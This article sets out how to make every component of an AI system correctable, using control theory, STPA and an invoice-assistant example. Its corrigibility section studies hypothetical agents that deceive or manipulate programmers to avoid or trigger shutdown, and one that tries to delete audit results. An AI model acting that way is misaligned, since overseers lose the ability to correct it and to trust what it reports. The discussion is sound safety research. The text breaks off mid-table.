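# Making every component of an AI system correctable: ground truth, updates and feedback paths

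## What it means for every component to be correctable

A deployed AI system includes more than its trained model. The model works from written instructions and looks things up in stored data, people and programs grade its output, and staff follow a procedure when they change any of this. A component is any part whose error can change what the system does, so the graders and the change procedure are components too. The design requirement is that every component be correctable, meaning that someone can check what it produces against the facts, someone can change it after an error, and news of the error reaches whoever can make the change.

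That last condition is easy to forget. Suppose a hospital pharmacy keeps vaccines in a cold store with a thermometer and an alarm. One night the compressor fails, the temperature rises past the limit, and the alarm sounds as it should, but in a corridor where nobody works at night. An on-call engineer could restart the compressor in ten minutes, but nobody calls her, and the stock spoils by morning. A better thermometer or a better engineer would not have helped, because nobody who could act on the alarm heard it.

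The thermometer and its alarm limit provided a check, which is a comparison of a component's output with a reference. Restarting the compressor would have been an update, a change to a component meant to remove an error. The pharmacy lacked a feedback path, the chain of steps by which the result of a check reaches the update of the component at fault. People who calibrate instruments routinely separate checks from updates. Calibration establishes how a gauge's readings relate to a standard, and adjusting the gauge is a separate job.

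Suppose a firm runs an AI assistant that reads supplier invoices, approves those that look right and refers the others to staff. An invoice arrives for 100 boxes of paper. Whether the assistant should approve it depends on how many boxes the supplier delivered, which is the ground truth. The accounts office does not have access to that fact, only to a delivery note signed by a warehouse clerk. The note is a reference, meaning a record, measurement or judgement used in place of ground truth. If the clerk signed for 100 boxes without counting and only 80 came, the assistant will approve the invoice, and the approval will pass a check against the note even though the payment is wrong.

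References in machine learning have the same weakness. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second program that has learned from human rankings to score outputs as people would. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) calls the reward model a map of human preferences, not the territory, and says it becomes unreliable in situations that the training data hardly covered. So a reference can be good when developers adopt it and bad a year later, even though it hasn't changed.

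### Seeing the state, moving it, and joining the two

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by measurement, has exact versions of most of these ideas. It describes a system by its state, which Kalman (1963) explained in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* as the least information about the past that suffices to predict the past's effect on the future. For a linear system whose workings stay constant over time, two equations cover everything:

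dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the state, u is the inputs an operator can apply, and y is the outputs the instruments show. The matrix A determines how the state changes on its own, B determines which parts of the state the inputs affect, and C determines which parts the instruments measure.

A system is observable if one can work out its starting state from a record of its inputs and outputs. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, find it more natural to define an unobservable state, which is one that produces the same outputs as the zero state for every input. Friedland's *Controllability and Observability* calls a system controllable if its inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time, and stresses that reaching only some states is not enough.

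A system can have one of the two properties without the other. Friedland constructs an artificial system with four state variables. After a change of coordinates, it splits into four independent parts. The last column of the table gives a rough counterpart for each part in the invoice assistant.

| Part | Does the input move it? | Does the output show it? | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Yes | Yes | An approval limit that staff can edit, with its effects in a weekly report |
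| x2 | No | Yes | A rented model whose misreadings staff can see but whose vendor will not alter it |
| x3 | Yes | No | Instructions for foreign-currency invoices, which staff can edit and nobody audits |
| x4 | No | No | A credit score from an outside agency, which the firm can neither inspect nor amend |

The way this system's output responds to its input depends on only one of its four state variables, so someone who studied only that response would think the system had just one. Kalman proved that, for linear systems in general, the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable. This does no harm in Friedland's example because the hidden parts decay on their own. If x3 had been unstable, even the smallest disturbance would have grown without limit, and the output would not have shown it.

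Even a careful check can measure the wrong thing. Friedland gives the example of a controller that moves a mass using only a speed sensor. It can hold the speed at exactly zero while the mass stays permanently ten centimetres from where it should be. The accounts office would have the same problem if its only check on the assistant were the share of invoices referred to staff. That share could hold steady at 12 per cent (again an illustrative figure) while the assistant referred the wrong invoices. A check can also fail because of its timing. Dahleh and colleagues take an oscillating particle and sample its position at intervals of exactly half its period. No number of these readings is enough to recover the particle's velocity, but sampling at shorter intervals removes the problem.

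Observability and controllability are still not enough, and here the theory has something precise to offer about the corridor where nobody heard the alarm. Take two quantities that do not influence each other, each with its own sensor and its own actuator (a device that applies an input). The second grows by itself:

dx1/dt = −x1 + u1

dx2/dt = x2 + u2

Sensors measure both x1 and x2, so the system is observable, and u1 and u2 can change both, so it is controllable. But if both actuators receive only the reading of x1, the second equation becomes dx2/dt = x2 + k·x1, and no choice of the gain k removes the growth in x2. If the second actuator instead receives the reading of x2, with u2 = −2·x2, the equation becomes dx2/dt = −x2, and any error in x2 decays to zero.

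In control theory, a fixed mode is a pattern of growth or decay that no permitted controller can alter. Alavian and Rotkowitz (2017), in *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures*, study systems in which each control input may use some measurements and not others. If every input may use every measurement, the fixed modes are exactly those that are uncontrollable or unobservable. Restricting which measurements each input may use can fix further modes, as happened with x2 above. If a simple controller without memory cannot move a mode under these restrictions, neither can a linear controller with memory. The designer can bring all other modes as close as they like to where they want them. According to *Structural Systems Theory* (2020), an overview of the field, systems under decentralised control often have such restrictions, with outputs that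 do not reach all the actuators.

These theorems concern linear systems, and neural networks are nonlinear, so it is unclear how far the results apply to AI. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear problems of this kind, and Alavian and Rotkowitz leave open the possibility that nonlinear or time-varying controllers might move some modes that linear ones cannot. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, still argues for applying control theory to AI. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour up to governance, each with its own state variables, measurable signals and means of control. As in the invoice office, people may discover a wrong objective at a high layer, in what the system does to its users, but have to repair it at a lower one, for instance in the training data. Perrier concedes that the states of the middle layers, where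 the learning happens, are only partly observable. His is a position paper, and it does not show that anyone can compute the fixed modes of a deployed language model. For now, control theory supplies a good set of questions to ask about each component, and a warning that a yes to two of them does not imply a yes to the third.

### Correctable and corrigible

In ordinary English "corrigible" means correctable. In AI safety it has a narrower sense, which goes back to *Corrigibility* by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). They observed that AI systems at the time were correctable because one could "simply stop the system and modify it arbitrarily", and asked what would happen once a system could interfere. They define an agent as corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, it must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, refrain from manipulating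 or deceiving them, tend to repair broken safety measures or report the breakage, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

An agent can have a reason to resist correction even if it has no malice. Suppose it chooses whatever action has the highest expected score on some measure U of how good outcomes are. If its programmers replace U with something else, the agent will stop pursuing U, and outcomes will then probably score worse on U. Since the agent still judges actions by U before the change, it has a reason to prevent the replacement, even if it fully understands that the programmers meant to give it a different goal.

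Soares and colleagues study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and show that rewarding the agent for shutting down when the button is pressed works only if the reward is the right size. For illustration, suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent, an orderly shutdown is worth 2, and the programmers press the button with probability 0.5. Carrying on as normal then has an expected value of 6. If the agent can cut the probability of a press to 0.1 through a deception that lowers the value of its work to 9, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it deceives. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 reverses the incentive. Carrying on is now worth 15, but alarming the programmers so that they press with probability 0.9, again lowering the value of work to 9, is worth 18.9. With these numbers, neither trick benefits the agent if the reward for shutdown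 is between 7.75 and 10.25, but that range shrinks towards 10 as the tricks take less work. Making the two outcomes exactly equal in value removes the incentive however little work the tricks take. It still doesn't satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' conditions, which include that the agent build only successors that also obey the button. They found no proposal that did, and described the problem as wide open. Nayebi (2026) restates their conditions as the starting point for new work.

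Correctability is a property of a system's whole arrangement of checks, updates and feedback paths, whereas corrigibility describes how an agent behaves when people try to use them. If the invoice assistant accepts every instruction and never interferes with an audit, it is corrigible, but the firm still cannot correct a supplier's account number that is stored in a vendor's database it cannot edit. A system can also be correctable when the agent inside it is incorrigible. Suppose every component has its check, update and path, but the assistant pursues a high approval count and tries to delete unfavourable audit results. The attempts fail because it lacks permission to write to the audit log, and staff replace the model.

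The second arrangement should not reassure anyone, because it lasts only as long as the permissions hold. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its makers if it could. An agent's corrigibility can also depend on one component being right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines agents that learn what people value and obey a shutdown instruction because it carries information about which actions turn out well. In its constructed scenarios, a programmer's error in the reward function was enough to remove the incentive to obey, so that component needs a check of its own.

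### Why aim for correctability at all

Chai argues that AI developers should "design for correctability, not for correctness", rather than try to get a system right before it goes into use and put little effort into repairing it later. He has in mind a system of modules that compete for computing resources and settle into some equilibrium. The people who draw the module boundaries and set the rules of competition have biases and blind spots, which end up in the design. The modules may also settle into a state that is stable but useless; his example is a system that produces bland, noncommittal answers because those put every module at the least disadvantage. And a design that suits its first environment may fail when the environment changes. Chai cites constitutions as a precedent, since the durable ones are those with a working procedure for amendment.

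For Chai, a correctable system has three properties. Human monitors can observe and interpret its current state. Drift towards bad behaviour produces signals they can detect. When they intervene, the system moves in the intended direction, without failing to respond or becoming unstable. The first two properties are a practical form of observability, and the third resembles controllability with an added requirement for stability.

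Chai's case rests on analogy with economic and political institutions, and it assumes that the monitors who notice a fault can act on it. In a large organisation, they often can't. The cold store would still pass on all three counts, since the temperature could be read, the drift set off an alarm, and the compressor would have responded to the engineer. His preference for repair over perfection also needs a limit, because correction after the event does little good when the harm is immediate. A firm that has paid a fraudster can fix the component that approved the payment and still not get the money back. But his argument seems right for errors that recur, as most errors of a standing component do.

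Every component must be correctable because a single uncorrectable one can keep reintroducing an error into all the others. Suppose the invoice assistant's model and its graders both learn from a file of past approvals that nobody can amend. Each round of training then brings back the mistake that staff have just removed. Control theory has a similarly strict result. Alavian and Rotkowitz show that a single unstable fixed mode prevents any linear controller with the permitted wiring from stabilising the system, however well it handles the rest.

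## Listing the components and stating what each one needs

If one uncorrectable component can undo the repair of all the others, an auditor needs a complete list of components and a test that each of them must pass. Research on compound AI systems, which combine several models, tools and databases, comes closest to supplying these. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, reviewed 26 methods for improving such systems automatically, found the mathematical descriptions inconsistent, and wrote a common notation. They treat the system as a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Node i turns its input X_i into an output

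Y_i = f_i(X_i; Θ_i)

where Θ_i holds the settings that developers can adjust, either numbers (such as a model's weights) or text (such as a prompt). Arrows carry outputs from node to node. To optimise the system, one looks for the version with the highest average score on a set of training queries, where a metric scores each final answer.

The graph is a good basis for a list of components. But the metric scores only the final answer, so two errors that cancel out don't lower the score. If the invoice assistant reads 100 boxes as 10, and a faulty price lookup multiplies the unit price by ten, the total is still right. The metric is also outside the graph, so the notation can't represent a mistake in the metric.

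*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) scores each component separately. It runs the system up to a given component, samples two candidate outputs from it, and runs the rest of the system on each to see which leads to the better final result on average. It then trains a scorer for that component on these comparisons. On five systems, the method beat strong rivals by an average of 11.92 per cent. Its weakness for correction is that every local scorer learns from the same final score, so if that score rewards wrong answers, the local scorers will too. *Optimas* also allows for components with no adjustable settings, but gives them no scorer. That makes sense for tuning, but a component nobody can change may still be the one producing the errors.

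*complete feedback*, an AI safety post on the Alignment Forum, approaches the requirement differently. It describes a hypothetical learner whose beliefs come from a market in which small programs, called traders, bet on claims. Feedback is complete if the trainer can insert any trader, and so can push against any belief. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the trainer supplies only rewards and observations, and no pattern of rewards can rule out the hypothesis that whatever the trainer rewards is good. The post argues that complete feedback is necessary for safety but not sufficient, because the trainer must still notice the bad hypotheses and push against them. The post is a brief sketch, and it covers what a trainer can tell a learner but not whether the trainer has any reference to check against.

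### A formal statement

No published formulation seems to cover the whole requirement. The one below combines Lee and colleagues' graph, Wu and colleagues' component-by-component scoring, and a condition on connected paths from both control theory and recent work on language models.

Let V be the set of components, with an arrow from a to b whenever a's output can change what b does. On a given case, component c produces y(c). The ground truth is y*(c), and the reference is r(c). Component c is correctable if it has all of the following:

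1. A check e(c), which compares y(c) with r(c), where c played no part in producing r(c) for that case.
2. An update u(c), which someone is able and permitted to make, and which can reduce the error. Write L(θ) for the average disagreement between y(c) and y*(c) when c has settings θ. If L(θ) is more than the owner can tolerate, some permitted setting θ′ has L(θ′) < L(θ).
3. A directed path from e(c) to u(c) that delivers the error in time. If the steps of the path take t1, t2, ..., tk, then t1 + t2 + ... + tk ≤ T(c), where T(c) is the longest the owner can afford to leave the error standing.

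The system passes only if this holds for every c in V.

The restriction on r(c) excludes checks that are bound to succeed. If the warehouse clerk fills in the delivery note by copying the quantity that the text extractor read from the invoice, the note will agree with the extractor every time. In the graph, this shows up as a path from c to the source of its own reference. (References can be wrong for many other reasons too.)

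The update condition refers to ground truth because matching a bad reference more closely doesn't repair a component. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) similarly requires developers to state what a security fix must achieve so precisely that nobody can pass off relabelled failures as a repair. The paper also helps explain what "delivers the error" involves. A useful record preserves the input and its context, the response, the versions of the system and its defences, and the criterion used to judge the outcome. An engineer who receives only a falling success rate has little to work with.

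The deadline T(c) depends on the harm. News of a misread total has to arrive before the next payment run to prevent the loss, but news that a referral threshold is slightly too generous can perhaps wait a month.

The people and programs that do the checking and updating also belong in V, which raises the question of who checks the last checker.

Control theorists have a version of the path condition that a computer can verify. *Minimum Cost Feedback Selection in Structured Systems* (Joshi, Moothedath and Chaporkar, 2017) studies linear systems in which the engineer knows which variables influence which, but not how strongly. It uses an earlier theorem about fixed modes, which are patterns that no permitted controller can alter. The theorem states that the wiring alone creates no fixed modes if and only if two conditions hold. First, from each state variable, it must be possible to follow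 the arrows through at least one feedback link and back to that variable. Second, some set of loops that share no nodes must cover all the state variables.

The earlier example with two sensors and two actuators failed the first condition because x2 was not on any loop that contained a feedback link. The time to verify both conditions for n variables grows roughly as n to the power 2.5, which is manageable even for large systems. But Joshi and colleagues prove that choosing the cheapest adequate set of feedback links is NP-hard when the links differ in cost, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

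An office with twenty components can ignore that difficulty, but it should still know that the test is one-sided. A system with bad wiring can't be corrected whatever its numerical details are, while good wiring shows only that correction is possible for almost all values of those details. The theorem is about linear systems, but the same caution applies to any diagram of an AI system. If the diagram shows a path from a check to an update, somebody still has to find out whether the path works.

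### Reynolds's five features

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) gives the fullest account of what a working path needs. He asks when the facts can correct a language model's output. He analyzes what he calls an arrangement, which is the model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers and reviewers that are live for a particular task. An arrangement has corrective control only if its live routes let it detect and repair a fresh discrepancy, which Reynolds says depends on five features.

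| Feature | What Reynolds requires | Place in the formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Changes in the relevant facts reach the arrangement | r(c) varies with the ground truth |
| Detectability | The arrangement can register a discrepancy against a standard it can consult | e(c) exists and runs |
| Independence of the checking route | The checking signal does more than reproduce the original error | c plays no part in producing r(c), and error overlap is low |
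| Attribution | The discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response | The path identifies c and leads to u(c) |
| Effective uptake | A discrepancy that someone has detected and traced can lead to an improvement early enough | u(c) reduces the error, and the path meets its deadline |

The word "live" excludes many cases. When developers train a model against a program that checks its arithmetic, all five features can be present while the program runs, but once training ends, information about a new error can't get back to the model. Reynolds observes that people still can't learn from such a model whether today's figure is right. A correction that a user makes in a chat has a similar limit, since it may last only until the conversation ends and not help the next user. An auditor should therefore ask which component an update changes, and for how long.

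Reynolds's most important point is that corrective control requires all five features to lie on one connected path. Suppose the invoice firm's contracts contain the right prices, its reviewers notice when the assistant accepts a wrong one, and its engineers retrain the decision model every week. Someone checking the features one by one might find all five. But if reviewers type their price corrections into the accounting package, and the retraining job reads only the labels "approve" and "refer", the model never learns about prices.

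Reynolds illustrates uptake with a thermometer connected to a monitor that compares it with a separate standard. The monitor raises a correct alert whenever the thermometer drifts, but everyone ignores every alert. Although the first four features are present, the people who ignore the alerts are part of the arrangement, so he counts this as a missing capacity rather than a low rate of correction. On this view, the cold store's path is as broken when an engineer hears the alarm and never comes as when nobody hears it.

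Independence needs a measurement as well as a diagram. Two models that learned from the same data can make the same mistakes even if neither sees the other's output, and no arrow in the graph would show it. Reynolds's measure is conditional error overlap, or error overlap for short: how often an evaluator repeats a component's error, among the cases where the component is wrong. In symbols,

O = P(evaluator repeats the error | component is wrong)

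In an illustrative case, the decision model gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong. Grader A passes 40 of these mistakes, an error overlap of 0.8, and never objects to a correct decision. Grader B passes only 10 of them, an overlap of 0.2, but objects to 50 correct decisions. B catches 40 mistakes and A catches 10, even though A is more accurate, at 96 per cent (40 errors) against 94 per cent (60 errors). B's needless objections are why Reynolds says to consider overlap together with false interventions on correct outputs.

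Developers have to measure how much the component's errors overlap with the evaluator's, using cases for which somebody has better information than either. A shared origin or an overall correlation between the two sets of errors is not enough to show how much they overlap. Developers do not always take this measurement. Reynolds discusses a deployed coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, with a separate classifier that blocks actions it classifies as destructive. The developers gave the classifier more information about the code repository, but nobody measured whether this made its errors differ from the agent's.

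Reynolds derives the five features from conceptual argument. He proposes experiments, such as comparing a checker from the generator's own lineage with a separately trained one of equal accuracy, but the paper's only data are simulated, and he says simulations cannot establish its empirical claims. He also declines to combine the features into a single score. Each must be present to some minimal degree and can vary above that. Anyone who wants a pass-or-fail result has to set the limits beforehand, such as an error overlap below 0.3 and delivery within five days.

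### Drawing up the list

All of this takes the set V as given, but it is easy to leave things out of it. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, describes a safety engineering method that helps. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst begins with the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, not a broken part. One hazard for the invoice firm is that it pays for goods it did not receive. An analyst who began with "the extractor misreads a total" would overlook every wrong payment that had another cause.

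Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram with at least five kinds of element: controllers, the processes they control, control actions, feedback, and other inputs and outputs. Controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or LLM agents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). A controller may control another controller. Elements with more authority go higher on the page, so control actions point down and feedback points up. In the invoice firm, the accounts manager is above the decision model, which is above the payment system. The manager controls the model through the prompt and the referral threshold. Weekly reports and reviewers' findings go up as feedback.

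The arrows represent information that can pass, whatever hardware carries it. In the handbook's example, a pilot on the ground steers a drone. The command goes through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter, a satellite and a receiver, but an early diagram needs only one arrow. An arrow records only that the design includes a means of sending the command or feedback. It doesn't imply that anyone will obey the command, or that the feedback will be accurate or even arrive. On Reynolds's stricter view, the arrow is a claim that someone has to test.

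Even so, the handbook notes that the drawing alone can make flaws obvious. Some controllers lack the feedback they need to choose a safe action. Some people receive feedback but have no power to act on it, which is a missing path in the sense of the formal statement. Two controllers may send conflicting commands to one component and have no way to notice the conflict.

STPA helps analysts find components that people forget, because every controller in its diagram acts on a process model, a set of beliefs about the thing it controls. For each controller, the analyst can ask what those beliefs are and where they are stored. STPA does not require a reference and an update for every component, so the analyst has to add these to the diagram.

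Many of the components that can be wrong are ones that few people would call part of the AI. A prompt may still tell the assistant to accept price differences of up to 2 per cent long after the firm has agreed fixed prices. A referral threshold of 0.9 depends on an assumption about how often the model is right when it reports 90 per cent confidence, and that assumption may become false when engineers replace the model but keep the threshold. Memory can carry a false note about a supplier from one session into all later ones, and a tool such as a currency converter can return last week's rate.

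Other components that are often forgotten are the ones used to make corrections. An automated grader can reward the wrong decisions. If the labelling instructions do not specify whether a partial delivery justifies a partial payment, every reviewer who interprets them the same way will make the same mistake. Retraining code determines which corrections become training examples, and a filter meant to remove duplicates could discard repeated reports of one fault. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that assessing individual updates is not enough once the mechanism that produces them can change.

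Safeguards belong on the list too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, considers a model that becomes more capable or autonomous than its safeguards allow for. The paper requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model. In such a case, a change in another component has made the safeguard inadequate, even though the safeguard itself has not broken.

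Published inventories tend to omit these items. Lee and colleagues record language models, retrieval, tools, code interpreters and image generators as the component types in their 26 methods. They treat graders as a source of learning signals and do not list the code that runs the optimisation as a component.

### How finely to divide the system

The list of components depends on where someone draws the boundaries, and a careless choice can make the requirement trivial. If the whole invoice assistant counts as one component, it will almost certainly pass, because staff can check its payments, they can change something about it, and news of mistakes reaches the firm somehow.

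A coarse diagram can make a system look more correctable than it is, because merging two nodes never removes a path and can create one that does not exist. Suppose reviewers send their findings to a data analyst, while an engineer in the same department edits the grader. If the diagram puts both people in one box labelled "finance systems", an arrow runs from the reviewers to the box and another from the box to the grader, so the path looks complete. If the two never speak to each other, giving each their own box shows that there is no path.

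A diagram can also be so detailed that some of its parts have no references of their own. The *STPA Handbook* recommends starting with an abstract diagram and adding detail. Its aircraft example starts with the wheel brakes, then adds the control unit that operates them, then the unit's separate duties. For correctability, a reasonable rule is to split a component whenever two of its parts would need different references or updates, or different people to repair them. The splitting can stop when there is nothing to check the parts against.

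A neural network's weights are the hardest case. Lee and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both treat a model as a single node, with its weights among the adjustable settings. This lets someone test the outputs by comparing each decision with a reference, and retrain the model if too many are wrong, but it hides the cause of the errors. A decision model that approves duplicate invoices may have failed to detect the duplication, or detected it and given it too little importance, and the error rate would be the same in either case.

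One could instead count the internal parts of the network separately. For most of them, nobody can say what the right output would have been on a particular invoice, so they have no check. One exception is Othello-GPT, which Reynolds discusses. It was trained to predict legal moves in a board game, and researchers found an internal representation of the board. When they altered the representation, the model's predictions changed. This representation has a ground truth, the actual position of the pieces, and outsiders can intervene on it. But the game is finite, and the list of moves determines the position exactly. An internal estimate of the invoice total might be checkable in the same way, but an internal impression that a supplier is trustworthy probably is not.

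A third option is to divide the model by behaviour, with separate entries for duplicate invoices, price differences and foreign currency. Each entry then has its own references and error rate, so staff can see when the model gets half of the foreign-currency invoices wrong, even if its average is good. The entries look as if staff could repair them separately, but they share one set of weights, so retraining on duplicates may damage the handling of foreign currency. This still seems the best choice for an office that cannot inspect the model's internals, provided that the list records which entries share an update.

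The size of the unit also affects how well updates work, though there is little evidence on this. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a machine-learning program from feedback. In one version the model could edit a single large function, and in the other it could edit a pipeline of several smaller functions with equivalent documentation. They ran each version five times on two prediction tasks and compared the results with human entries on a public leaderboard. On a task about a fictional spaceship's passengers, the best program built from many functions beat 86.6 per cent of entries, against 72.7 per cent for the single function. On a house-price task the single function did better, beating 75.6 per cent of entries against 54.6 per cent for many functions.

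Those are the best of five runs, and the average accuracies on the spaceship task were nearly identical, at 79.65 and 79.69 per cent. The experiment also measured general improvement, not the repair of a known error. It therefore gives no reason to prefer large units or small ones, though it does suggest that the choice can matter. Nie and colleagues complain that engineers rarely make this choice explicit. They cite a survey in which only 9 per cent of agent systems used any automated optimisation, and they suspect that unstated choices like this one are part of the reason.

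### The invoice assistant, component by component

In the invoice assistant, a text extractor turns each scanned invoice into a supplier, a quantity and a price. Contract retrieval searches an index of the firm's contracts and returns the one that seems to apply. The decision model, a language model, reads all this along with the delivery note, follows its prompt, and outputs its confidence that the firm should pay. If that confidence is above the referral threshold, the assistant approves the invoice. Otherwise it sends the invoice to human reviewers, who also look at a sample of approvals. An automated grader, a second language model, marks every decision right or wrong. A weekly retraining job adjusts the decision model using verdicts from the grader and the reviewers.

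The reviewers' row in the table includes their labelling instructions. The assistant keeps no memory between invoices. Outside sources, such as the agency's credit score, would need their own rows. All figures are illustrative.

| Component | Check | Update | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extractor | A clerk types in 50 scanned invoices a week without seeing the extractor's reading | An engineer changes the extraction rules or replaces the model | Each mismatch opens a ticket for the engineer the same day |
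| Contract retrieval | | Records staff correct the index | Staff can open a ticket for the records team |
| Decision model | Reviewers compare 100 decisions a week with the delivery note and the contract on screen | The retraining job adjusts the weights | Corrected cases enter the next weekly training set |
| Prompt | A program runs 200 past invoices with known outcomes after every edit | The accounts manager rewrites the prompt | The manager sees any failures before the edit takes effect |
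| Referral threshold | An analyst counts wrong payments at each level of confidence | The accounts manager changes the number | The manager receives the count every month |
| Automated grader | Reviewers mark 40 of its verdicts afresh every month | An engineer edits the grader's instructions | |
| Human reviewers | A second reviewer repeats one case in 20 without seeing the first verdict | The team leader retrains staff or rewrites the labelling instructions | The team leader goes through disagreements every week |
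| Retraining job | A program compares the old and new models on invoices kept out of training | An engineer changes the code or restores the old model | A bad result blocks the release and alerts the engineer |

The firm has filled 22 of the 24 cells, or 92 per cent, but the system still fails the requirement. The two empty cells do more damage than that percentage suggests.

Contract retrieval has no check. Suppose a supplier's price fell from £12 to £10 a box in July, but the index still returns the old contract. An invoice arrives for 100 boxes at £12. The decision model compares it with the old contract, finds that the prices match, and approves £1,200, which is £200 too much. The grader reads the same contract and marks the decision right, and so do the reviewers, who see that contract on their screens. For errors of this kind, the error overlap of both evaluators is 1, however careful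 they are. The records team's ticket system works, but nobody has a reason to open a ticket. If the firm later discovers the overpayments, it may well blame the decision model and retrain it, even though the model's decision was correct for the contract it was given.

Reviewers can check the grader's verdicts and an engineer can update its instructions, but no feedback path connects the two. Suppose the grader overlooks invoices that charge for delivery twice, and reviewers find this mistake in 8 of the 40 verdicts they re-mark. They enter the result in a spreadsheet, but the engineer who could fix the grader's instructions with one sentence has never seen it.

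Each week the retraining job takes in 100 reviewer verdicts and 2,000 grader verdicts, about 400 of which would be wrong at that rate. Even if all 100 reviewer verdicts concerned double charges and were right, the wrong verdicts would outnumber them four to one. The decision model learns to approve double charges more consistently every week.

The firm can supply the missing path with almost no effort, since someone only has to send the engineer the spreadsheet. Adding the missing check will take more work, because the firm would first need a record, separate from the index, of which contract was in force on which date.

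## Finding ground truth for each component

The invoice firm still needs a record of which contract was in force on which date. Its lawyers keep the signed contracts in a filing cabinet, so a clerk could compile the record in a few days without using the index that the assistant searches. But this new reference could also be wrong. The clerk could mistype a date, and a signed contract won't include a discount that two managers agreed by telephone. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, claims that no feedback is perfect, so anyone choosing a reference needs to know what kinds of errors it tends to have.

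### Six kinds of reference

The table ranks six kinds of reference by how directly each depends on the facts. The ranking is rough because a careful expert can be more reliable than a careless measurement.

| Reference | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome, such as a supplier's complaint | Low, if someone already records it | Weeks to years | Actions actually taken, where somebody noticed the result | Something else caused the outcome |
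| Physical measurement, such as a recount of boxes | Labour or instruments for every case | Minutes to days | Whatever someone can count or measure | It measures a slightly different quantity |
| Proof or executable test | High to write, almost nothing to run | Seconds | Properties that someone can state exactly | The stated property differs from the intended one |
| Expert judgement | High for every case | Hours to months | Almost anything, in small numbers | Oversights and vague standards |
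| User rating | Almost nothing | Seconds to days | Many cases, from users who choose to respond | Users reward what they can see and what suits them |
| Another model's verdict | Low | Seconds | Every case | It repeats the component's own mistakes |

Later outcomes come first because they are the consequences the firm cares about, but the firm may hear about only some of them. A supplier who receives £200 too little will complain, while one who receives £200 too much may keep quiet. If complaints were the firm's only reference, it would conclude that the assistant almost never overpays.

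Counting the boxes again would settle how many arrived, provided nobody had moved them. More often, a firm relies on a record of earlier measurements or calculations, which can be accurate and still describe the wrong quantity. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a program that compares language models' claims about chemistry with published databases. One property it checked was the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. The program flagged 116 band gaps as errors, but 107 of them were correct. The database values were calculated with a method that underestimates the gap by 1 to 2 electronvolts, whereas the models had given experimental values. The firm would have the same problem if its contracts listed prices before tax and its suppliers' invoices included tax.

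The comparison can also go wrong. When Polat and colleagues tried their method on physical constants, accuracy seemed to rise from 84 to 99 per cent. A line-by-line audit traced almost all of the gain to a fault in the code that read numbers from the models' answers. After they fixed the code, accuracy was 95.0 per cent without the method and 95.7 per cent with it.

Proofs are the strictest references, but someone has to translate the problem into a formal language first. The research organisation Epoch AI has a set of 68 conjectures written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. An existing Google project supplied 50 of the translations, and AI produced the other 18. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* acknowledges that a Lean check is meaningful only if the translation is correct, and that errors may remain. A valid proof of a mistranslated conjecture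 would pass the check even if it didn't solve the original problem.

Experts can judge work that nobody knows how to formalise, but they are slow. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes a test in which AI systems tried to prove ten research-level results. The graders spent two days on intensive review, although reviewing a proof usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. They accepted proofs with minor, easily patched flaws. Some answers were so close to the threshold for acceptance that the best model scored "six or seven" out of ten.

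User ratings are quick and plentiful, but users can rate only what they notice. A warehouse manager who likes to keep suppliers happy might rate the assistant highly for fast approvals, including the wrong ones. A language model used as a judge can cover even more cases. Polat and colleagues found that such a judge was precise where their program could not extract the claim, but they warn that it can produce the same false facts as the model it judges. Their judge also did not provide a correct value to use in a repair.

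The kinds of ground truth near the bottom of the table are still worth having because they cover cases the others never will. The firm can check every invoice against a cheap reference and a random sample against an expensive one to measure how often the cheap one is wrong.

### What audits of references have found

People rarely publish audits of their own references. The main exceptions are audits of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers or tests attached. Three audits from 2026 found more faults than most users of these benchmarks probably expected.

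SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from open-source software and asks for a repair. The reference is a set of tests, most of them written by the people who made the original repair. In 2024, OpenAI tried to clean up the benchmark by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of some of these tasks. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. The third audit concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI published the corrected version in June.

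| Benchmark and date | Faulty tasks | What the share refers to | How the auditors found them |
|---|---|---|---|
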